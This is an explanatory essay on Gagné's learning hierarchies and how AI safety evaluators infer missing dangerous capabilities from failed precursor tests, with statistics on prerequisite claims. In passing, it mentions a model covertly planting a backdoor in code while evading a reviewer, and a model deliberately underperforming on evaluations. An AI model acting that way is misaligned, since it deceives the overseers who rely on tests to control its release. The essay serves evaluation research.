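# Learning hierarchies in human instruction and the order in which AI systems gain capabilities

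## What it means for one skill to come before another

A prerequisite claim is a claim that nobody can acquire a higher skill without first acquiring a lower one. Teachers make such claims whenever they plan a course. In the 1960s the American psychologist Robert Gagné based a theory of instruction on them, and other researchers then tested the theory on pupils, with mixed results. People who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities now rely on claims of the same form. They often cannot test for the dangerous capability itself, because running the whole task may be unethical or too costly (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). So they give the model a precursor task, which tests for something simpler that they expect to appear first, and they take failure as a sign that the model does not yet have the dangerous capability.

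If nobody can have a higher skill B without a lower skill A, then anyone who lacks A also lacks B. These two claims are logically equivalent, so the second is true only if the first is. Having A does not guarantee having B, since a child who subtracts perfectly may never have seen long division.

Long division, for example, uses subtraction. To divide 952 by 4 on paper, a pupil sees that 4 goes into 9 twice, takes 8 from 9, brings down the 5, takes 12 from 15, brings down the 2 and takes 32 from 32. The pupil subtracts three times to reach the answer, 238. American school standards follow the same order. OSPI's *Common Core State Standards for Mathematics* (2022), from Washington State's education office, puts fluent subtraction of whole numbers in grade 4. Illustrative Mathematics, which publishes teaching material for these standards, lists fluent division by the standard algorithm under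 grade 6.

A teacher who finds that a pupil cannot subtract can safely conclude that the pupil cannot carry out a division procedure that uses subtraction. But the pupil may still be able to find 952 ÷ 4 by multiplying upward: 4 × 200 is 800, 4 × 230 is 920, 4 × 238 is 952. This is an alternative route, a way of performing the higher skill without the supposed prerequisite. Even in this simple case, the teacher cannot infer from the lack of the prerequisite that the pupil lacks the higher skill.

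*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a comparable pair of skills for AI. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a back door, a hidden weakness that lets whoever knows about it get past a program's security. To write one covertly, a model has to produce code that works, plant the flaw, and keep a reviewer from noticing. It is hard to imagine a model that could do all that but couldn't write a simple sorting function. Barnett and Thiergart also find the order plausible, but they think nobody can currently justify the general assumption behind it rigorously.

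### Four relations

Part of the difficulty is that "A comes before B" can express at least four different relations:

- **Component:** A is a step in performing B.
- **Prerequisite:** nobody can acquire B without having A first.
- **Difficulty order:** A is easier than B, so more learners (or more models) pass a test of it.
- **Teaching order:** learners meet A earlier than B.

Subtraction and the standard division procedure satisfy all four relations, at least approximately, which is why the example seems convincing. Other pairs of skills satisfy some of the relations but not others.

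Tailors' apprentices learn the steps of making a garment in reverse order, so they learn to cut out the cloth late. The blogger mchua (2012), in *cognitive apprenticeship case studies in software engineering*, quotes an account of their training: apprentices start by attaching buttons and hemming cuffs, then learn to sew pieces together, and so come to see why the tailor cuts the pieces as he does. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, attributes part of apprenticeship's success to learners seeing the whole task by watching, which spares them long practice of isolated subskills.

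The tailors matter for the AI case because a component skill can be necessary for a capability and still give no early warning of it. If an apprentice learns to cut last, a test of cutting will separate those who can make a whole garment from those who cannot, but the apprentice will pass it only at about the time they can do so.

A component also belongs to a particular method of doing a task. Desmarais, Giroux and colleagues, in *Assessing the Structure of Knowledge in a Procedural Domain*, studied users of the word processor WordPerfect. To replace a word throughout a document, a user can find and change each occurrence by hand or use the search-and-replace function. Finding each occurrence by hand is a component of the first method, but a user who knows the function doesn't need that skill.

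Prerequisites that are not components of the later skill are harder to find. Someone who learns to knit from a printed book, with no teacher or video, must be able to read in order to learn, but does not read while knitting. Reading is a prerequisite here only because the book was the only way to learn. *Prerequisites for Growth*, a section of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, compares mental skills to building a house, where the walls must go up before the roof. That order also depends on the method, since a builder with enough scaffolding could start with the roof. A claim that one skill must come before another assumes that only certain ways of learning are available, and that assumption needs checking for a new kind of learner.

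The difference between a component and a prerequisite for learning also matters when a learner forgets. A knitter who loses the ability to read can go on knitting. Models can lose abilities too. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint on predicting when a capability will appear during training, reports that the small language model Pythia-70m lost an ability called induction, roughly the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, late in training. Suppose a model needed A to acquire B and then lost A. A tester who looks only at the finished model would see it fail A and wrongly conclude that it lacks B. That conclusion would be justified if B still used A as a component, or if the tester had checked for A throughout training and never found it.

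Difficulty order is the weakest ground for the inference, and the easiest to mistake for a stronger one. *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* (Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues, 1990), a paper on testing pupils with as few questions as possible, gives an example in which neither piece of knowledge depends on the other. A student who can name five of the nine US Supreme Court justices can most likely also name the vice president, so the examiner need not ask. Nobody has to learn the vice president's name before learning the justices' names; more people just happen to know it. The pattern probably holds for American students, but a foreign law student who has read the Court's opinions and ignored the rest of American politics could pass the harder test and fail the easier one.

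This kind of pairing can look like dependence in the data. Desmarais and his co-workers give an example with 30 people and two items. Of the 21 people who know the harder item, 20 (95%) also know the easier one, which looks like near-necessity. But 28 of all 30 people (93%) know the easier item, so knowing the harder item barely raises the chance of knowing the easier one. The link fails the researchers' second criterion, a chi-square test of whether the two items are related at all. An easy task will look like a prerequisite for nearly every hard task, whether or not the two are related.

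One skill can also be taught before another without being a prerequisite for it. The same American standards place rounding whole numbers in grade 4 and finding the greatest common factor of two numbers in grade 6. No step in finding a common factor involves rounding, and a child could learn to find one without knowing how to round. Curriculum writers have to put topics in some order, and they choose part of that order for convenience.

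These relations constrain one another a little. If A is a true prerequisite of B, learners keep A once they have it, and the two tests are fair, then at least as many people must pass A as pass B. A reversed difficulty order is therefore evidence against a prerequisite claim. The expected order is only weak evidence for one, because many unrelated pairs of skills show it too.

For a teacher, it may not matter much which relation links two skills. Desmarais and colleagues deliberately treat precedence and greater complexity as interchangeable, while noting that they are different. In their diagram of mathematical problems, division lies under algebra because the algebra problem contains a division. Calculus lies under the proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours suffice to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match) only because anyone able to prove it would surely know calculus.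 Both links help an examiner guess what a student knows, as long as the student resembles earlier ones. An AI model trained in a new way may not resemble earlier models, so a link based only on difficulty may not hold for it.

Writing on AI safety does not always distinguish components from prerequisites. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a proposal for standardising companies' safety policies, defines "precursory capabilities" as smaller preliminary components of a high-impact capability which a model "needs to have" in order to unlock it. The definition draws on *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), which sorts such capabilities into zones that lead towards a red line. Developmental psychologists have met the same ambiguity in the word "precursor". Lancaster University's glossary entry *Antecedent-consequent relationships* distinguishes a weak sense,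 in which a precursor simply comes earlier, from a strong one, in which the later event would not occur without it. According to the entry, the strong sense is notoriously hard to establish in human development, and researchers have mostly assumed it because the earlier and later behaviours looked alike and their timing suggested a link.

### How a language model learns

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, usually in phases.

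In pretraining, the first phase, the developer runs an enormous mixture of text through the model, including web pages, books and computer code. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next piece of text a little better. Developers usually shuffle the mixture, so a primer on fractions and a paper on number theory can turn up in the same batch. Pretraining therefore typically has nothing like a school syllabus, and the idea of a teaching order hardly applies to it. Fine-tuning comes next and continues the same sort of training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers mix and repeat these phases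 in various ways.

During training, the developer periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the model's parameters. Researchers can load an old checkpoint and give it a test written today, whereas a teacher cannot go back and test a pupil as they were last year. But if skills A and B both appear between two neighbouring checkpoints, they will seem to have appeared at the same time.

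### What the AI inference needs

Evaluators use a failed test in two ways, which Barnett and Thiergart treat separately. In one, an existing model fails a test of skill A, and evaluators conclude that it lacks skill B now and that the company can release it. This conclusion requires that A be necessary for B, with no other route to B that the evaluators overlooked.

Falmagne and colleagues point out that a student who solves three linear equations in three unknowns may know any combination of three methods: using determinants, inverting a matrix, or adding and subtracting equations as in Gauss's method. Failing a test on determinants therefore doesn't show that the student can't solve the system. To conclude that, an examiner would need to know every possible method and find that the student fails at all of them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to list all the ways people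 could misuse AI, since they can try to understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no way to justify a claim to such a complete list for AI systems that act autonomously, because those systems may reach a harmful result by means that no human would use.

Necessity need not be perfect to be useful, and a little probability shows how far it can slip. Write $P(\bar{A}\mid B)$ for the exception rate, the share of models with B that fail A. Then

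$$\frac{P(B\mid \bar{A})}{P(\bar{B}\mid \bar{A})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\bar{B})}\times\frac{P(\bar{A}\mid B)}{P(\bar{A}\mid \bar{B})}.$$

In an invented example, evaluators start at even odds that a model has B, and 60% of models without B fail A. If one in twenty models with B is an exception and fails A, a failure on A lowers the probability of B from 50% to about 8%. If one in four is an exception, the probability falls only to about 29%. Researchers can count exceptions among pupils, but there may be few or no models with a dangerous capability, in which case the evaluator's exception rate is a judgement about how the two skills relate.

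The other use concerns models that do not exist yet. A model fails A today, so the developer carries on training, and expects to see A appear in time to stop before B does. Necessity alone does not license this, as the tailors' apprentices show. The developer also needs a warning gap, an interval of further training or time between the arrival of A and the arrival of B. Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the points in training at which the two capabilities appear, $\Delta$ the amount of training between one test and the next, and $r$ the training that goes by before the developer reacts to a result. In the worst case A appears just after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. So the developer needs

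$$t_B - t_A > \Delta + r.$$

Necessity guarantees only that the left-hand side is not negative. Barnett and Thiergart add that the two capabilities might arrive together if a third factor produces both. They also say that no method exists for predicting the size of the gap, "or even the existence" of one.

There has since been some progress on measuring the gap between a warning signal and the capability it precedes. The preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports a signal that combines a measurement inside the network with a gradual improvement in behaviour. The signal appeared at about 84% of the training needed for the capability, and the forecast interval puts the capability at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the signal's training step. A signal at step 10,000 would therefore put the capability between steps 11,100 and 13,600. If the signal appeared just after a test at step 10,000,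 a developer who tests every 2,000 steps would find it at 12,000, possibly too late. With tests every 1,000 steps, the developer would find it at 11,000, with as few as 100 steps left in which to act. This is one preprint's result, and it offers no confirmed explanation for the lead, but the forecast can be tested. The preprint advises laboratories to measure the interval at their own scale and to check it again after any change to the training recipe that could shift the timing.

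Companies have taken a rougher approach. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers set a safety buffer in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. They then choose a pass condition for their tests that they take to indicate that the model is one buffer away from the dangerous threshold.

Both uses also assume that a test shows whether the model has A, when it only shows whether the model passed. A pupil can fail a subtraction test through carelessness, and a model can fail because the evaluators gave it a poor prompt or no tools, or because it deliberately underperformed. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) responds to Barnett and Thiergart's doubts by proposing that policymakers read test results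 as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. That is sensible, but a lower bound on A puts no upper limit on B. If the model may be better at A than its score suggests, a failed test no longer shows that A is missing, and the margin has to cover the shortfall in elicitation as well as the uncertainty about the gap.

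## Gagné's learning hierarchies and how they are built

Gagné came to the idea of prerequisites through a lesson that taught some people well and others badly. The lesson, which he and L. T. Brown reported on in 1961, used programmed instruction, in which learners work alone in small steps, to teach people to find formulas for the sums of number series. In *Learning Hierarchies* (1968), his presidential address to the American Psychological Association's division of educational psychology, Gagné recalled that he could have attributed the differences between learners to intelligence. He suspected instead that the lesson required skills that it did not teach and that only some learners had.

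### Working down from the final task

To find the missing skills, Gagné worked backward from the final task. The analyst first writes down that task as something a person can do, such as "subtract whole numbers of any size" rather than "understand subtraction". The analyst then asks what a person would have to be able to do to succeed at it "provided he is only given instructions". This wording comes from Gagné's 1962 paper "The Acquisition of Knowledge", as quoted in *Instructional theory* (2024), an unsigned review essay from the late 1970s reposted on a blog. The answers form the next level down, and the analyst asks the same question about each one until the answers are skills that the learners presumably already have.

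The condition about instructions limits how large each step can be. If pupils have all the lower skills and still need twenty practice problems before they can manage the higher one, the analyst has left out a lower skill.

In an undated lecture recorded at Florida State University, Gagné applied the question to subtraction. The table lists the skills he named, using his numbering, with sums added as examples.

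| Skill | What the pupil can do | Example | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final task | Subtract whole numbers of any size | 6,003 − 2,458 | 4, 8, 9, 10 |
| 10 | Borrow across a zero | 403 − 168 | 7 |
| 9 | Borrow in neighbouring columns | 523 − 187 | 7 |
| 8 | Borrow more than once, in columns that are not neighbours | 5,283 − 1,729 | 7 |
| 7 | Borrow once, in any column | 462 − 138 | 5, 6 |
| 6 | Take a one-digit number from a two-digit number by borrowing | 14 − 8 | 1 |
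| 5 | Recognise when a sum requires borrowing | 14 − 8, but not 18 − 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Subtract column by column without borrowing | 87 − 35 | 1 |
| 1 | Do simple subtraction | 8 − 5 | |

A teacher who follows this hierarchy should make sure students have learned skill 7 before teaching skills 8, 9 and 10, but can teach those three in any order.

### The number-series study

The 1962 study used the task from the programmed lesson, writing a formula for the sum of a number series. The series 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 and so on will do as an illustration. A learner can set out the running totals in a table:

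| Number of terms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total so far | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

Each total is half the product of the number directly above it and the number diagonally above it to the right. For instance, 6 is half of 3 × 4. The sum of the first $n$ terms is therefore $n(n+1)/2$.

To find a formula this way, a learner must be able to locate an entry in a table by its row and column, follow straight and diagonal lines between entries, and fill in the missing number in an equation. These were three of the nine lower skills in Gagné's analysis. He stressed that they have no logical connection with number series. A learner needs them to get a formula out of a table.

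He then tested seven learners, ninth-grade boys according to *Instructional theory*. None could do the final task, though two had every lower skill and the others lacked at most four. The skills formed a Guttman scale, meaning that any learner who had a given skill also had all the skills below it. Gagné taught each boy the lower skills he lacked, then gave him spoken or written directions for the final task but no practice on it. Six of the seven produced formulas for four series they had not seen before.

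That result, after so little teaching, is good evidence that these skills, plus directions, are nearly enough for the final task. It is much weaker evidence that the skills are necessary, because Gagné's 1968 account describes no comparison group that received the directions but lacked the lower skills. The Guttman pattern is also relevant to whether the skills are necessary, since one boy who had a higher skill but lacked a lower one would have broken it. But every boy passed at least the five lowest skills, so none of them could have shown that a learner can do without those.

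A second study looked at adding positive and negative whole numbers. Among learners who had acquired a skill immediately below one of the final tasks, 73% achieved that task, compared with 9% of those who had not acquired the skill. Gagné interpreted this as substantial positive transfer, meaning that having the lower skill made the higher one easier to learn. Part of the gap, though, could come from quicker learners picking up both skills. The 9% who achieved the task without the lower skill are exceptions to the hierarchy, unless the tests misjudged them.

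### Two claims in one diagram

Gagné made two claims about this kind of diagram, and he did not always distinguish them. The first is that lower skills transfer positively to higher ones. His 1968 criterion required the lower skills to help so much that a person could learn the higher skill from verbal instructions alone. The second is that the lower skills are necessary for learning the higher ones. In the lecture he explained that, strictly speaking, the analyst should look for the skills whose absence would make learning the new one impossible.

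Learning one skill can make another easier to learn, which is called transfer, without being necessary for it. Pupils who know their multiplication tables learn long division much faster than pupils who don't, but a pupil without the tables can still do long division slowly by repeated addition. AI evaluators' use of precursor tasks depends on necessity, while Gagné's early evidence was mostly about transfer.

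### How Gagné revised the theory

The title of the 1962 paper refers to "knowledge", and for some years Gagné applied the method to knowledge in general. By 1967 he had extended it to the social sciences. He and a student also drew up a hierarchy for teaching fourth-graders to forecast the weather from a chart laid over a map. Each entry seemed like something a child would need to know. The children learned little from the lessons based on the hierarchy, and Gagné found almost no sign of transfer from one level to the next.

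Gagné concluded in 1968 that the weather diagram had never been a learning hierarchy, because it listed things a child should know instead of things a child should be able to do, such as reviewing in turn how each factor affects an air mass. From then on he confined hierarchies to what he called intellectual skills, which he compared to the subroutines of a computer program, and excluded facts that people can state. Solving an anagram takes both skill in guessing likely letter combinations and knowledge of a stock of words. Gagné thought that skills build on one another but facts need not, since a child can learn the whole alphabet without first learning which letters are vowels.

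The distinction is sensible, but he drew it after the lessons had failed, and he admitted that he did not yet have a satisfactory analysis of weather forecasting. He defended the general theory in a similar way. When R. C. Cox and G. T. Graham found in 1966 that their proposed order for some arithmetic skills was wrong, they rearranged the skills and confirmed the new order. Gagné thought such a failure counted against the particular hierarchy, not against hierarchies in general. That is fair for one failure, but if analysts may always rearrange the diagram, no single study can refute the theory, and it has to be judged by how often their first attempt is right.

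Gagné also gave up any claim that a hierarchy shows the only way to learn something, or the best way for a particular person. He said it shows the way that will probably give the most transfer across a group of learners when the teacher knows only their starting skills. By then he had read about an experiment in which adults learned equally well from a programme whose steps came in scrambled order. He replied that the order in which a lesson presents its topics differs from the order in which skills support each other. In the lecture, which mentions Richard White's studies of learners in Australia and so is later than the address, he described hierarchies as a guide to an "adaptive sequence" that starts from what each pupil can already do. He suggested the name "instructional maps" for the looser diagrams that other writers had drawn for literature and social science.

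By the 1985 edition of his textbook *The Conditions of Learning*, Gagné had made the limits of learning hierarchies part of a general scheme. The third chapter, *What Is Learned* (Gagné, 1985), divides everything people learn into five kinds: intellectual skills, verbal information, cognitive strategies, motor skills and attitudes. In 1968 he had remarked that some writers might call intellectual skills "cognitive strategies", but the 1985 scheme makes cognitive strategies a separate category, the skills by which people manage their own attention, memory and thinking. Only intellectual skills form a hierarchy, in which higher-order rules require simpler rules, rules require concepts, and concepts require discriminations, which are abilities to tell one thing from another. For example, a child must be able to see the difference between silver and other colours before learning to recognise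 a dime.

So the theory covered less and less, but Gagné did not weaken its claims about what it still covered. In the address, he allowed that some learners will never acquire a particular lower skill on their way to the final task. In the 1985 chapter, he stated without qualification that learning any intellectual skill depends on having learned one or more simpler ones. He also treated a skill's prerequisites as components that the learner combines to make the new skill. The 1962 study fits this description less well, because a person who has found a formula can keep using it without drawing up a table again.

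### How finely to divide a task

One difficulty is that two competent analysts can draw different diagrams of the same task, one with five boxes and the other with fifty. In Gagné's 1985 chapter, even the rule that a gallon consists of four quarts breaks down into the concepts gallon, liquid, quart, four and "consists of", and these break down further.

How finely a diagram divides skills affects what a failed test means. If a teacher's diagram has a single box for subtraction beneath long division, the teacher might test that box with 403 − 168. A pupil who gets stuck on the zero fails the test but may then divide 952 by 4 correctly, because none of the three subtractions in that division requires borrowing. This pupil is an exception to the coarse diagram, but Gagné's finer diagram accounts for the result, since the pupil has skills 1 and 4, which the division uses, and lacks only skill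 10, which it doesn't use. The subtraction skills needed also depend on the division. Dividing 912 by 8, for example, requires skill 6 because it includes the step 11 − 8.

Finer boxes therefore make it safer to claim that a lower skill is necessary for a higher one, but they also make testing the lower skill less useful. Almost everyone who can do long division can solve 8 − 5, but so can almost everyone else in the class, including the many pupils who cannot divide, so the test rules out very few people. To separate the pupils, a teacher needs to test a harder lower skill, which is more likely to include something that the higher skill does not use.

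Gagné's question partly determines how large each step should be. A step is the right size if learners who have all the skills on one level can learn the next from instructions alone. If they can't, the analyst should look for a missing box. The result of this test depends on the learners and on the quality of the instructions. In the lecture, Gagné allowed that able pupils can learn skills 5, 6 and 7 together, so for them a single box would be enough.

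White, whose work *Instructional theory* summarises, made the division of tasks a separate stage of research. The analyst proposes ways of splitting each element and then investigates whether the parts are different skills. At least 150 learners then work through a teaching programme with built-in test questions, and the analyst removes the links that the results do not support. White offered this procedure as a compromise because a strict experiment on every link is impractical. A hierarchy of twenty skills would need 74 experimental groups. The procedure guards against one analyst's arbitrary choices, but it cannot check a division that nobody proposed. *Instructional theory* also cites R. B. Miller's warning that the quality of a task analysis depends largely on the analyst's expertise.

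### More than one way to learn a skill

A hierarchy can also go wrong when a learner reaches the higher skill by another route, a possibility Gagné himself raised in 1968. The learner may skip a level, transfer a skill from another field (as when practice in spotting number patterns helps someone classify letter patterns), or combine skills in a way the analyst did not foresee.

Gagné's number-series task can be solved in at least one other well-known way. To add the numbers from 1 to $n$, one can write the series forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the $n$ columns adds up to $n+1$, so twice the sum is $n(n+1)$. A boy who used this method would not need to read patterns off a table of totals, so a tester who found that he lacked that skill could not tell from this whether he could find the formula.

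Gagné answered in the address that a hierarchy describes a group, and that no diagram could practically include every route individuals might take. This is a good answer for planning a course, but it doesn't help someone who wants to infer from one learner's failure what that learner cannot do.

In the lecture he was firmer, saying that a bright student who seems to skip skills 5 and 6 actually learns them at the same time as skill 7. This reply preserves the claim that the lower skills are necessary, and it can be tested, since students who jump straight to skill 7 should afterwards pass tests of 5 and 6. But it accounts only for skipping. It doesn't cover the boy who adds the series to its reverse, because he doesn't learn to read the table along the way.

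An analyst could avoid the problem by defining the higher skill by its method. If "long division" means the written procedure with its subtractions, nobody can do long division without subtracting. Two sets of critics thought that hierarchies were true only by definition in this way. Soulsby (1975), whose argument appears in *Instructional theory*, pointed out that if an analyst defines a chain of responses as a sequence of simple stimulus–response links, the links must come before the chain. D. C. Phillips and M. E. Kelly went further in the same year and called the experiments that tested hierarchies irrelevant, because the order of the subtasks was part of what the complex task meant.

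The criticism is sound where every prerequisite is a component of a fixed procedure. It doesn't apply to the number-series hierarchy, since the idea of a formula for a sum does not include the idea of a table. Whether a learner needs the table skills is therefore an empirical question that a study can answer.

### Allowing for "or"

Knowledge space theory, the basis of the work by Falmagne and colleagues on testing pupils with few questions, allows for alternative learning routes. Doignon and Falmagne (1985) began with a large, fixed set of problems in a field and defined a person's knowledge state as the set of those problems the person can solve. The theorist lists the states that can occur instead of drawing arrows between skills. A tester may infer that someone who cannot solve problem A cannot solve problem B only if no possible state contains B without A.

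Gagné's 1985 chapter happens to contain a good example. A person planning to cut a board has to find the difference between two lengths, one measured in eighths of an inch and the other in sixteenths. Gagné lists three subordinate skills:

- **M**, multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number, as in 1/8 = 2/16;
- **D**, dividing the top and bottom by the same number, as in 6/16 = 3/8;
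- **S**, subtracting fractions that already have the same denominator.

Let F be the problem 6/16 − 1/8. A pupil who has M can turn it into 6/16 − 2/16 and get 4/16. A pupil who has D can turn it into 3/8 − 1/8 and get 2/8. Both answers equal a quarter. The pupil therefore needs S together with either M or D, and a state $K$ can contain F only on this condition:

$$F\in K \;\Rightarrow\; \{S,M\}\subseteq K \ \text{ or }\ \{S,D\}\subseteq K.$$

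If pupils can learn S, M and D in any order, there are eight possible states without F, one for each combination of the three skills, including none. Three more states contain F, namely {S, M, F}, {S, D, F} and {S, M, D, F}, which makes eleven. If an analyst read Gagné's list as a strict hierarchy in which F requires all three skills, {S, M, D, F} would be the only possible state with F, and the total would be nine. A pupil in {S, M, F} or {S, D, F} would then look like an exception.

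In this model, failing S rules out F, and so does failing both M and D, but failing only one of M and D does not. For the problem 5/16 − 1/8, however, a pupil who works with these three skills must have M, because 5/16 does not reduce to eighths and D is therefore no help.

Doignon and Falmagne assumed that combining any two possible states always gives another possible state, a property called closure under union. For example, {S, M, F} and {S, D, F} combine to give {S, M, D, F}. What two states have in common need not be a possible state. These two share only S and F, and a pupil with just those could solve the problem without being able to convert either fraction. In a strict hierarchy, where every link means "and", the common part of two states is always a possible state as well. Dropping that requirement allows links that mean "or". Koppen and Doignon (1990) describe the 1985 result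 as a one-to-one match between knowledge spaces and "surmise systems", which are a slight variant of AND/OR graphs, diagrams whose links can mean either "all of these" or "any one of these". *Surmise Systems* (Falmagne and Doignon, 2011) is a chapter on the concept in their book *Learning Spaces*.

The word "surmise" is apt because the theory covers what a tester may infer, not why the inference works. Falmagne and colleagues' example of the Supreme Court justices and the vice president would produce the same kind of link as S and F. A knowledge space alone cannot show which of its links are prerequisites and which only reflect an order of difficulty.

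The hierarchy also contains only the routes that someone has put in or found in pupils' answers. The pupil in Gagné's example is measuring a board and probably has a tape measure. The pupil can count the marks from 1/8 inch to 6/16 inch and get four sixteenths without using S, M or D. If pupils may use the tape, a pupil who fails S, M and D may still solve F.

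## How a prerequisite claim is tested

To test a prerequisite claim, a researcher tests every learner on both skills, sorts the learners by their two results and counts the exceptions. An exception is a learner who passes the test of the higher skill but fails the test of the lower one, such as the pupil who solves the board problem with a tape measure but fails the tests of all three fraction skills.

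| | Passes the higher test | Fails the higher test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the lower test | Fits the claim | Fits the claim |
| Fails the lower test | Exception | Fits the claim |

The claim is that nobody can acquire the higher skill without the lower one, so only learners who seem to have the higher skill but not the lower one count against it. If tests were always accurate, one such exception would refute the claim. Because tests are sometimes wrong, researchers have to decide how many exceptions are enough to reject it.

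### Gagné's index

In his early studies Gagné summarised this table in one number, which he called the proportion of positive transfer. Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, give the formula as

$$P=\frac{n_{\text{both}}+n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{both}}+n_{\text{neither}}+n_{\text{exceptions}}},$$

where $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number of learners who pass both tests and $n_{\text{neither}}$ the number who pass neither. A value of about 0.90 counted as verifying the order of the two skills. The formula ignores learners who pass only the lower test. Its name is unfortunate, because the formula uses nothing but two test results per learner and can give a high value when there has been no transfer at all.

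Suppose a school has 200 pupils, of whom 180 can whistle and 60 can do long division. Whistling has no bearing on division, so 30% of whistlers and 30% of non-whistlers can divide. Then 54 pupils can do both, 14 can do neither, and 6 can divide but not whistle. The index is (54 + 14) / (54 + 14 + 6), or 0.92, so whistling counts as a prerequisite of long division by Gagné's standard.

Now take another 200 pupils, and let the lower skill be subtraction. Of these pupils, 160 can subtract, including all 60 who can divide, so the prerequisite is real. But one in ten of the pupils who can subtract makes a slip and fails the subtraction test. Six of the 60 dividers therefore fail it, which again gives 6 exceptions. In all, 56 pupils fail the test, 40 because they cannot subtract and 16 because they slipped. If the two tests were unrelated, 30% of those 56, about 17 pupils, would be able to divide.

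| | Whistling and division | Subtraction and division |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | 54 | 54 |
| Pass only the lower test | 126 | 90 |
| Pass neither test | 14 | 50 |
| Exceptions | 6 | 6 |
| Gagné's index | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Exceptions expected if the skills are unrelated | 6 | 17 |

The index barely distinguishes a strict prerequisite from no relation at all. The number of exceptions distinguishes them only when compared with the number that the pass rates would produce by chance. Six exceptions are good evidence that the skills are linked if seventeen would be expected by chance, but no evidence if six would be. In the first case, the test's error rate accounts for the six exceptions.

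An evaluator who wants to infer something from a failed lower test also needs both the exception rate and the rate at which pupils without the higher skill fail that test. In both schools, exactly one in ten pupils who can divide fails the lower test. But 30% of pupils who fail the whistling test can divide (6 of 20), the same share as in the whole school, while only 11% of those who fail the subtraction test can (6 of 56). This is because 10% of pupils who cannot divide fail the lower test in the whistling school, compared with 36% in the subtraction school.

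When two skills are unrelated and the lower one is at least as easy as the higher one, the expected index is never below two thirds. It equals two thirds when half the learners pass each test, and it rises towards 1 as the lower skill gets easier. According to Phillips and Kane, Gagné suggested that chance alone would give an index between .25 and .50, which is far too low for the way people use the index.

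Phillips and Kane tested the index with children. They drew up a hierarchy of 33 skills in adding whole numbers and wrote three questions for each skill, counting two right answers as a pass. One group of 111 children in grades 3 to 6 answered the questions in the hierarchy's order. Another 111 children answered the same questions in a partly random order, with the lower and upper halves of the hierarchy shuffled separately so that no child would meet the hardest sums first. Phillips and Kane then treated each order as a hierarchy and computed the index for each pair of neighbouring skills. The index averaged .97 for the hierarchy's order and .96 for the shuffled order, in which only three links fell below .90.

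Phillips and Kane wanted a replication with more children and complete shuffling, because their version kept some of the original order. But the result is what the arithmetic predicts, and any other result would be surprising from children who could do either most of the sums or few of them.

They attributed the problem to learners who had mastered both skills of a pair or neither, and thought it inappropriate to use these data. But excluding those learners does not help. In the whistling school, it leaves 126 pupils who can only whistle against 6 exceptions, and in the subtraction school 90 against 6, so whistling now looks like the better prerequisite. The difference between the two remaining counts always equals the difference between the numbers of pupils who pass each test (126 − 6 = 180 − 60), so it measures only the order of difficulty. Distinguishing the two schools requires counting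 the pupils who pass neither test.

John Carroll of Educational Testing Service found a better use for the whole table. Lauren Resnick and Margaret Wang describe his method in a paper in Educational Testing Service's *Developments and Assessments in Educational Centers and Laboratories* (1969). Carroll took phi, a correlation between two pass-or-fail results, and divided it by the largest phi that the two pass rates allow. When the lower skill is the easier one, this ratio simplifies to

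$$\frac{\phi}{\phi_{\max}} = 1-\frac{\text{exceptions observed}}{\text{exceptions expected by chance}}.$$

The ratio is 0 for whistling and 0.64 for subtraction (1 − 6/16.8). These values are much less misleading than 0.92 and 0.95. But test errors lower the ratio, so a strict prerequisite scores 0.64 instead of 1. Carroll's procedure also treats whichever test more learners pass as the prerequisite, so the order of difficulty determines the direction of the link, however strong the association is.

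Researchers who test a whole chain of skills at once have the same problem with pass rates. They often use Guttman's reproducibility, which is 1 minus the proportion of responses that are errors. Resnick and Wang required a reproducibility of at least .85 for the counting skills they tested in kindergarten children. Matching written numerals appeared to be a prerequisite for counting, which they attributed to nearly every child being able to match numerals. They did not believe that learning to match numerals would help a child learn to count, and they removed the link from their revised hierarchy. Phillips and Kane's shuffled addition test had a reproducibility of .91.

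### Allowing for errors in the test

One way to check whether exceptions are real is to retest those pupils. If the six pupils who can divide but failed the subtraction test merely slipped, and pupils slip one time in ten, probably at most one of them will fail a second subtraction question. If they cannot subtract, all six will fail it.

Statisticians can do this for everyone at once by asking several questions about each skill. White and Clark's *A test of inclusion which allows for errors of measurement* (1973) derives a test of the hypothesis that everyone in a population who has one skill also has another, using two or three questions per skill. A simplified case, without lucky guesses, shows why the extra question is valuable. Suppose the 160 pupils who can subtract each answer two subtraction questions, with a 90% chance of getting each one right. About 130 get both right and 29 get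 exactly one right. The remaining 41 or so get neither, and nearly all of them are pupils who cannot subtract.

The tester doesn't know the error rate or how many pupils have the skill, but can recover both. If $s$ is the chance that a pupil with the skill answers a question correctly, then

$$\frac{\text{exactly one right}}{\text{both right}}=\frac{2s(1-s)}{s^2}=\frac{2(1-s)}{s}.$$

The observed ratio is 29/130, which gives $s = 0.9$. Dividing 130 by $0.9^2$ gives about 160 pupils with the skill. A divider who can subtract has a 1% chance of missing both questions, so slips should produce about 0.6 such exceptions among 60 dividers. Six would be far too many to attribute to slips and would be strong evidence against the claim.

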